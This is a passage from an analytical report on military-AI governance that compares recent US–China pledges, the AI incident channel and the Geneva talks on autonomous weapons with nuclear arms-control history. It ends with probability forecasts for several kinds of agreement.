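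Governments could also compare their positions, since they can't both be right that they have an 80 per cent chance of winning. This would help most if they were nearly level, as the superpowers were by the time of SALT. If the comparison showed that the United States did have an 80 per cent chance, China would want the limit more, but Washington would still refuse it at any risk below 5.7 per cent.

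Reducing the advantage of winning the AI race may be more practical, because a country can start without its rival's permission. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can get through the transition safely whichever country leads. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could fall a year behind and still defend itself, it would have less reason to race and much less reason to attack a rival's data centres.

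The most direct form of resilience would be to protect nuclear forces from AI through quieter submarines, backup communications and command systems that don't depend on software a rival could break into. The reasoning behind the ABM Treaty implies that the United States should want China's forces to survive as well, since a Chinese leader who trusts them to survive can wait in a crisis. Washington has been reluctant to say that it accepts vulnerability to China, and its planned Golden Dome missile defense system suggests that it does not.

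The two countries could go further and promise not to use AI to hunt each other's missile submarines. That would be the closest AI equivalent of the ABM Treaty in purpose. It would be much harder to check than the ABM Treaty was, because navies already collect underwater sound for many reasons, and the software that picks out a submarine can run on an ordinary server.

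## What have states agreed on military AI, and which nuclear steps does it resemble?

Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments issued several declarations on military AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and 128 states agreed to spend two more years working on rules for autonomous weapons. None of these steps caps or bans a weapon, or gives a rival a way to check compliance. The superpowers took many similar steps around their nuclear treaties, and a few led to limits.

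### The declarations

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States also presented its own political declaration there, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to test systems carefully, to have senior officials oversee the most sensitive uses of AI, and to ensure that operators can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

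An early draft also committed states to human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the version they endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

Support for the summit texts then fell. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the final text. The United States and China did not endorse it, although both had endorsed the 2023 call.

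The American position changed at the United Nations too. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee approved a broad resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Two years earlier, the United States had been recruiting other governments to endorse its own declaration. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains more of this shift than any change in the technology. A government can drop a political declaration without giving notice or a reason.

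### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a single-sentence statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in the Indian newspaper Mint that it took more than a year to negotiate. He says China tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing meant visibly differing with Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva earlier in 2024 to discuss AI risks. That meeting produced no significant results, though Sullivan says it identified areas that needed more work.

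Sullivan negotiated for one side, so he has reason to present the sentence as an achievement. But if he is right about how long it took, even a promise that required neither military to give anything up was slow to arrange.

The promise is also narrow, because it covers the decision to fire but not the software used to detect an attack or advise the president. A 2025 UN resolution went further. Its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and United Nations records list France, Israel, Russia and North Korea among the opponents. The United States had voted against it in committee. Nuclear powers seem willing to promise that a person will decide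 whether to fire, but much less willing to accept rules for the warning and advisory systems that person relies on.

### The channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

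*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government has said which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each would have to tell the other. American officials also disagreed about how open to be. Bessent had said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, but Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

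A channel also helps only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The understanding of 19 November 2026 is broader than the 2024 sentence because it concerns military action in general. The evidence for it is what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

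Bessent also described it in different ways. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses which vehicle to hit, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every target after that to machines.

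The Chinese account doesn't make clear which version Xi accepted. In the state news agency's report, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's call to keep AI under human control is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. The report also presents this as Xi's statement, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents.

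American delegates at that week's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva gave some support to Bessent's account. They said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. But the delegates represent the same government as Bessent, and they described a discussion rather than an agreement. Most likely, the presidents exchanged general remarks about human control, and Bessent made them sound more definite than they were.

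In 2024, by contrast, both governments had published the same sentence, so either could quote it to the other. A pledge without inspectors offers little more than that. The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed wording, so Chinese diplomats would have no text to cite if China thought an American commander's use of AI had broken it.

### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone, such as some mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

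In September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defined these weapons and set out possible elements of an agreement, but left open whether the agreement would be binding. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Two months later, Bessent announced that humans would always be involved.

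Supporters of a treaty took the issue to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. On 29 October, the committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China and eight other states abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

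| Year and body | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution called for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Attention to the problem and a report on states' views |
| 2024, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | A meeting in New York |
| 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completing the experts' text, with a view to later negotiations |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

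Support has stayed almost level while the request has grown from a report to negotiations, which is some progress for the treaty's supporters. But the United States moved away from them. United Nations records show that it neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution, and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the only opponents in 2024 were Belarus, North Korea and Russia.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted one year to negotiate a binding protocol. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for the same schedule. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding document. Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates never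 formally adopted an agenda.

After talks that ran through the last night, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that this wording replaced "negotiate", and that Russia had insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

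The main groups wanted different things:

- **Russia** resisted binding rules and, diplomats told *The Guardian*, deliberately dragged out the talks.
- **The United States** also opposed binding rules, but the same diplomats said it looked for wording that everyone could accept.
- **Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey** preferred a non-binding agreement. France had joined 50 states in October in calling human control over the use of force urgent, so a government can support the principle and still refuse a law.
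- **China** says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos*. In 2021 it supported a ban only on using these weapons, which would leave it free to develop them.
- **More than 95 states** spoke in favour of a treaty, by the count of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

China gives up very little by holding its position as long as Russia and the United States can be relied on to block a treaty. Nobody will know whether China is sincere until one of those two countries stops blocking it.

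The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was still open. One reason for doubt is that the convention's previous review conference, in 2021, told its experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021). Delegates reused a verb from that instruction five years later. They did make some progress, and now have a draft definition, a single instrument to work on and a date for deciding its legal form.

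### The nearest nuclear counterparts

The ratings below are judgments. The 2024 pledge and the Shenzhen understanding would both restrict how states use AI, but neither has any means of enforcement.

| Step on military AI | Legally binding? | Does it limit anything? | Can a rival check it? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration and REAIM texts | No | No | No | Declaratory pledges |
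| Biden–Xi sentence, 2024 | No | AI deciding on nuclear use | No | Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | No | No | Only whether the other side answers | The 1963 hotline |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | Unclear, since the wording varies | No | A declaratory pledge, but unwritten |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | No rules yet | No | Nothing to check yet | The 1968 agreement to hold SALT |

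The Geneva mandate is the only step that could produce rules for a class of weapon, so the nuclear step it most resembles is SALT. The resemblance is weak, because SALT came from a 1968 agreement between two governments to discuss limiting weapons they both had, whereas the 128 governments in Geneva agreed only to draft a text, after Russia insisted on removing the wording about limits. The mandate doesn't commit them to negotiate, which even the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of the nuclear powers.

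If the convention stays blocked, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The nuclear precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Nothing on the list matches the accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. Each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each would notify the other at once of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. The agreement did not limit any weapons, but officers on duty could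 use it to determine what to report.

The AI channel has no such list, and writing one would be harder than it was in 1971. Reporting an accidental missile launch revealed little, because the other side's radars would detect the missile anyway. But a government that reported losing control of a hacking program would reveal that it had the program, and perhaps which networks the program was built to enter. The government might also take days to notice that anything had gone wrong.

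### Lonergan's case for calling it confidence-building

Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks in November 2026 that people should judge the US–China steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. She doesn't consider the steps arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and neither side can verify or enforce them.

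She doubts that AI arms control is possible now. The great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired, cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, and neither country knows how much military advantage it would be giving up. But both would lose from a war that software started by mistake. She cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that, by one account, nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

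Communication links set up between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War have had some modest success. The two governments used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other. In 1987, they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange messages, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. Obama used that link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

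Lonergan also warns that governments can easily abandon these measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Talks can also become an end in themselves. She adds that a broken promise can still be useful, because a rival that departs from agreed behaviour gives early warning that something has changed.

Her classification seems right, but it makes the AI steps look slightly stronger than they are. She describes confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding, whereas the hotline and accidents agreements were signed and had specific terms. The September channel has so far only been announced, so it falls short of the Cold War measures as well as the treaties.

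### Did confidence-building lead to limits?

Supporters of the AI steps can reply that small measures come first and limits follow, as the hotline came nine years before SALT, but the nuclear record only partly supports this.

| Step | What followed |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A partial test ban within weeks, from separate talks; no cap on missiles until 1972 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | SALT I eight months later, from the same talks |
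| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Safer conduct between warships, but no treaty limiting navies |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | A worldwide American nuclear alert four months later |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Compulsory inspection of military exercises in 1986, then limits on tanks and aircraft in Europe in 1990 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | The INF Treaty three months later, which used the centres to send notifications |
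| Promises not to aim missiles at each other, 1994 (US–Russia) and 1998 (US–China) | No limits that can be traced to them |
| Joint centre for sharing missile warnings, agreed in 2000 | It never opened |

Limits quickly followed a small step only in 1971–72 and 1987, and in both cases the two governments were already negotiating those limits. The SALT delegations had set up the working group that drafted the accidents agreement, so that small step came out of the talks on limits. The United States and China are not negotiating limits on AI.

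The agreements that began in Helsinki are the best evidence that small measures lead to larger ones. In 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. In 1986, they made this compulsory and added inspections that the host could not refuse, and in 1990 most of them accepted limits on weapons. Each agreement gave armies practice in something the next one needed. But the process took 15 years, and Gorbachev came to power partway through. A government that wants better relations will sign both small measures and large ones, so their order doesn't show that the small ones led to the large ones.

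Countries' promises not to aim missiles at each other are the closest match for a promise about AI. A country kept such a promise by changing the target data in its missiles' computers, a change that outsiders could not see and crews could reverse within minutes. The American and Chinese presidents exchanged this promise in 1998, and nearly three decades later the two countries still have no agreement limiting their nuclear weapons. The 1985 statement about nuclear war shows how much the results of a declaration depend on the circumstances. Reagan and Gorbachev issued it while their negotiators were working on missile limits, and the INF Treaty followed two years later. Five nuclear powers repeated the statement in 2022, but no limits followed.

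The nuclear steps that contributed to limits required someone to do a regular task, such as sending a notification or receiving an inspector. The September channel could become such a step if the two governments wrote down what each must report. Crewless ships and aircraft operating near the other side's forces would be an easy place to start, since the other side can already see them. The two militaries have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, and the planned memorandum on crisis communications could extend those rules to crewless vehicles.

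## How likely is an agreement on military AI, and how soon?

The United States and China have already announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, and they may well sign a more detailed agreement within five years. They are much less likely to sign a treaty that caps weapons or limits the training of AI models. The chance of one by the end of 2031 is probably well below one in ten.

### Two arguments from the same history

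Optimists about military AI argue roughly as follows:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most important weapons while they were bitter rivals.
2. They took partial steps before they trusted each other.
3. Their ways of checking compliance were weak at first and grew stronger.
4. Washington and Beijing can therefore begin with weak agreements now and strengthen them later.

Pessimists draw on the same events:

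1. The superpowers capped their missiles only once they had roughly equal forces, weapons they could count and satellites to count them with. Military AI mostly lacks these conditions.
2. Reaching that point took decades.
3. Nuclear technology changed more slowly than AI does, so rules that took as long would cover obsolete systems.
4. Meaningful limits are therefore unlikely to arrive in time.

The optimists are right that rivals can agree. In May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign the SALT agreements. But this example doesn't show how often rivals reach such agreements.

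Governments can also change position when a promise requires little of them, as China did in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, after what GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes as months of resistance. But the optimists need small steps to lead to large ones, and the nuclear record contains little evidence that they do. Limits quickly followed small steps only when the two governments were already negotiating those limits.

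The missing conditions that pessimists point to are a serious obstacle to limits on weapons, but much less of an obstacle to other agreements. The 1963 hotline, for example, did not require equal forces or a way to count anything. One of the missing conditions, rough equality between the two sides, could also still emerge. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), argues that China is catching up in advanced models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so it has good reason to refuse a ceiling now. The Soviet Union refused Johnson's missile freeze in 1964 for a similar reason and accepted one in 1972, when it had caught up.

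How soon to expect an agreement on military AI depends partly on why nuclear arms control took so long. If the superpowers spent those years working out what arms control was, AI negotiators can save time by borrowing existing hotlines, counting rules and inspection methods, but these will save much less time if the superpowers were mostly waiting for parity in their arsenals. Parity explains the timing of SALT better, so people who expect a long wait for limits on military AI like those on missiles have the stronger case.

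Nuclear forces changed quickly between 1946 and 1972, when the superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs, ICBMs, missile submarines, photographic satellites and MIRVs. Perry World House argues that the pace of AI matters less than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it, and that an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. This is plausible for nuclear command, where officers are cautious about new software, but shakier for the Pentagon's general-purpose models, whose supplier can change within months, and for drones in a war.

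### When does the clock start?

A simple way to turn history into a forecast is to measure how long an earlier agreement took and assume the same chance of success every year. The Baruch Plan came 26 years before SALT I, which suggests a yearly chance of 1 in 26. The chance of an agreement within five years is then

1 − (25/26)⁵ ≈ 18 per cent.

A different starting date gives a very different answer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, and a partial ban came nine years later. Treating that as a yearly chance of 1 in 9 gives about a 45 per cent chance of an agreement within five years.

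| First proposal | Agreement signed | Wait | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | SALT I, 1972 | 26 years | 18% |
| Johnson's missile freeze, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 | 8 years | 49% |
| Nehru's appeal, 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 years | 45% |
| Nehru's appeal, 1954 | Complete test ban, 1996 | 42 years | 11% |
| Irish proposal, 1958 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 10 years | 41% |

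The two SALT rows describe the same treaty. Johnson's proposal was much closer to the final agreement than Baruch's, but a forecaster who counts from 1964 leaves out the years before anyone proposed something so modest. The wait for a complete test ban is long even by this measure, and the ban still isn't in force 72 years after Nehru's appeal.

The estimates of 18 and 45 per cent are both very uncertain because each is based on a single case. Even if the yearly chance was constant, a wait of 26 years is statistically compatible with a five-year chance anywhere from about 0.5 to 51 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For a wait of nine years, the range is about 1 to 87 per cent.

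The table is also limited to cases that succeeded. It omits Khrushchev's 1959 proposal for general disarmament, which has never led to an agreement. A forecaster who ignores such proposals will be too optimistic.

The chance of a nuclear arms control agreement also changed over time. It was close to zero in 1950, when neither side could count the other's weapons, and high in 1971, when both were settling the details. A forecast based on the average of 1 in 26 would have been too high in 1950 and too low in 1971.

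The starting date for AI is just as hard to choose. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, so a nine-year wait would have ended in 2023 and a 26-year wait would end in 2040. Counting from the first summit on military AI, in 2023, moves those dates to 2032 and 2049.

A better sample would include failed proposals. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Researchers could use it to calculate how often proposals succeed. They would still have to decide which proposals resemble one about AI, because an average over all of them would include proposals as different as setting up hotlines and abolishing armies.

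### Verified agreements became rare after the 1990s

A broader count of agreements supports the pessimists on verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them by how much oversight they provide. Agreements in the top category let an independent body check compliance. Those in the next category only require states to report on themselves, and those in the third only let states raise concerns. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight.

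States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, has now expired. If the rate of two every twenty years continued, the chance of at least one more such agreement in the next five years would be about 39 per cent. That estimate covers all weapons and all groups of states, so the chance for military AI alone would be much smaller.

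The analysis came out of the same two-day event in April 2026 as the Uppsala scores for verification, so the categories are probably rough. Part of the decline may also be because there were fewer obvious subjects left for agreements. By 2000, states had already agreed to ban chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". That fits the 1990s, when inspectors gained access as the Cold War ended, better than it fits SALT I. Two distrustful governments could sign SALT I because each could monitor the other by satellite without permission. Most limits on military AI would need the kind of access inspectors gained in the 1990s, because satellites can't see software. SALT I is the optimists' best example, but it relied on a verification method that mostly wouldn't work for AI.

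### What do published forecasts say?

Foreign-policy specialists expect little from AI governance in general. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses to a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026. More than 80 per cent of respondents rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the median answer was 29. This score measures coherence, not the probability of a treaty, and the survey covered civilian rules as well as military ones. Most respondents (84 per cent) were from North America.

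The respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules for many countries. CFR called that "a dim prospect", although the survey closed before the two governments announced their incident channel in September.

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, has asked more specific questions:

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance |
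|---|---|---|
| US and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same question | August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| US and China sign such a treaty | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| US signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | October 2025 | 5% before 2031 |

The July figures come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), and the August figures from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. The much higher January figures, in Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, came from only 19 forecasters. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, which usually requires ratification, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a group that small, a few people changing their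 minds can move the result a long way.

The August estimate implies a chance of about 3 to 4 per cent a year, which is close to the 1 in 26 from the Baruch Plan, though probably by coincidence. The question's criteria are loose, because a treaty that only monitored AI development would count.

For autonomous weapons, the 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) put the chance at 5 per cent, which looks reasonable given American opposition to binding rules since then. However, all of these forecasts are more than a year old and predate the 2026 summits.

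### A forecast for each kind of agreement

The probabilities below are judgments informed by the nuclear record and published forecasts, not calculations. The kinds of agreement are ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Agreement | Conditions from the nuclear case that it needs | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China list of AI incidents that each must report | Shared fear of accidents | 50% | 65% |
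| Joint pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers that humans will decide on nuclear use | Shared fear of accidents | 35% | 50% |
| Autonomous weapons treaty without the US, Russia and China | Experts with a common aim, and public pressure | 30% | 50% |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons that the US and China both accept | An agreed definition, and some way to check compliance | 6% | 15% |
| US–China limit on the number, type or location of a fielded AI weapon | Countable units, satellites or inspectors, and rough parity | 4% | 10% |
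| US–China limit on training AI models | All of the above, plus a shared theory of the danger | 3% | 10% |

An incident channel doesn't require either government to give up a weapon or allow inspections, and the two sides only need to agree on which incidents it would cover. The forecast is still no higher than 50%, because governments can leave a channel vague for years and claim credit for it anyway. Poor relations can also stop the work, as American arms transfers to Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks in 2024.

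In 2024 the United States and China promised each other to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, so the next step would be to bring in the other nuclear powers. Russia is the main obstacle, since it has opposed similar wording. Perry World House thinks cooperation may be easier on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* suggests that the 2024 statement may lead to discussion of harder military questions.

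A pledge like this is easy to make partly because outsiders would struggle to check it. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked forecasters whether neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command systems by 2028. One forecaster put the chance at 60 per cent for the United States and 70 per cent for China, but gave only a 35 per cent chance that the public would learn of the American case by 2038, and 15 per cent for the Chinese one. Such software might only clean up a radio signal, which would not break a promise about who decides to fire. But if its presence can stay secret for a decade, it would be even harder for outsiders to tell whether it had influenced a decision.

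Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could have a treaty fairly soon if they stopped waiting for the states that block it. Wan and colleagues recommend copying the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2007, states frustrated with the consensus rule in Geneva agreed on a goal before they began negotiating. They set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the convention. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons run until the end of 2028, so a similar process started afterward could finish around 2031.

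A treaty of this kind could stigmatize the weapons without limiting the armed forces that matter most to the US–China rivalry. Any binding rules that both countries accepted would have to be weak or limited to weapons that neither much wants.

Large crewless ships and aircraft are the best candidates for limits on fielded systems because they are the easiest to count. But neither government has proposed a cap on them, and both are still finding out what the weapons can do. Perry World House says one obstacle to agreement is the wish to keep options open while a technology is in its early stages. A cap would become more likely if both governments built similar fleets and found them expensive.

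The most ambitious proposals would limit AI development itself, which would require a rival to stop work on systems that don't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. One reason for optimism is that the United States and China already measure AI in similar units. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill both identify advanced systems by training compute, which suggests a common reference range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

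A shared unit is useful, but a domestic rule requiring certain companies to test their models is very different from a promise to a rival to stop training them. The US and Chinese governments also don't share a view of the danger. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says Chinese leaders don't see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese companies have less computing power, so AI that improves itself seems a long way off to them.

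The estimate of 3 per cent is well below the Metaculus figures because it only counts agreements that impose a limit, not just monitoring. It is also the least certain estimate in the table. A frightening failure of a general-purpose model could hurt civilians in both countries, so the two governments could agree to limit training before they agree to limit drones.

### Does faster technology help or close the window?

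Wan and colleagues argue that states have limited time to act before their armed forces become too dependent on autonomous systems to give them up. Something similar happened with MIRVs, which the United States finished testing while arms control talks continued.

Faster technology can shorten that period, but it can also make governments act sooner. The United States and China announced their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, much as the US-Soviet hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. Talks on autonomous weapons, however, have not sped up in 12 years.

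Suppose that each year there is a 4 per cent chance of an agreement and a 10 per cent chance that an agreement becomes permanently impossible. The chance of ever reaching one is then about 4 ÷ (4 + 10), or 29 per cent.

| What faster technology does | Yearly chance of agreement | Yearly chance of closing | Agreement ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| Speeds up both equally | 8% | 20% | 29% |
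| Speeds up only the closing | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Speeds up only the diplomacy | 8% | 10% | 44% |

If AI speeds up politics and weapons programmes equally, any agreement would come sooner, but the chance of reaching one would stay the same. The evidence so far suggests that diplomacy has sped up for communication channels and promises, while weapons programmes have sped up for nearly everything else. Faster technology therefore probably makes an agreement to limit weapons less likely.

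A missed chance for an agreement can come again, though the second attempt may also fail. START II would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles more than two decades after the first chance to ban them, but it never took effect.

### What should change these forecasts?

People most often mention an accident as the event that could prompt an agreement. In the CFR survey, more than 70 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked an expert panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. Panel members most often expected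 the cause to be infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

Even an accident that kills many people may not lead to an agreement. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Maven system, which still listed the school as a military site. Eight months later, the United States voted against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Maven is only an advisory system, so those rules might not have covered it. But the case suggests that an accident should greatly change the forecast only if leaders in both capitals think it could have happened to them and agree that AI caused it.

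A war or serious clash between the United States and China should lower every estimate except perhaps the one for incident channels. More than half of the CFR respondents expected a conflict to fragment governance. The nuclear record is more mixed, since the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline, but that crisis ended without a war.

Some quieter events would be more informative. One is whether the Geneva experts recommend a binding instrument in 2028. Another is whether the American president who takes office in January 2029 returns to the political declaration the United States wrote in 2023. A third is whether the two countries let scientists test a way of monitoring chips in both. Suppose the chance of such a test by 2030 is 50 per cent if a limit on training is coming by 2036, and 10 per cent if it isn't. Seeing the test should then raise the forecast for that limit from 10 per cent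 to about 36 per cent.

Another summit promise of human control should barely change the forecast that a limit on military AI is coming. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Leaders can make such promises whether or not they intend to accept limits. If the chance of another promise is 90 per cent when a limit is coming and 70 per cent when it isn't, a new promise should raise a forecast of 10 per cent to only about 12.5 per cent.
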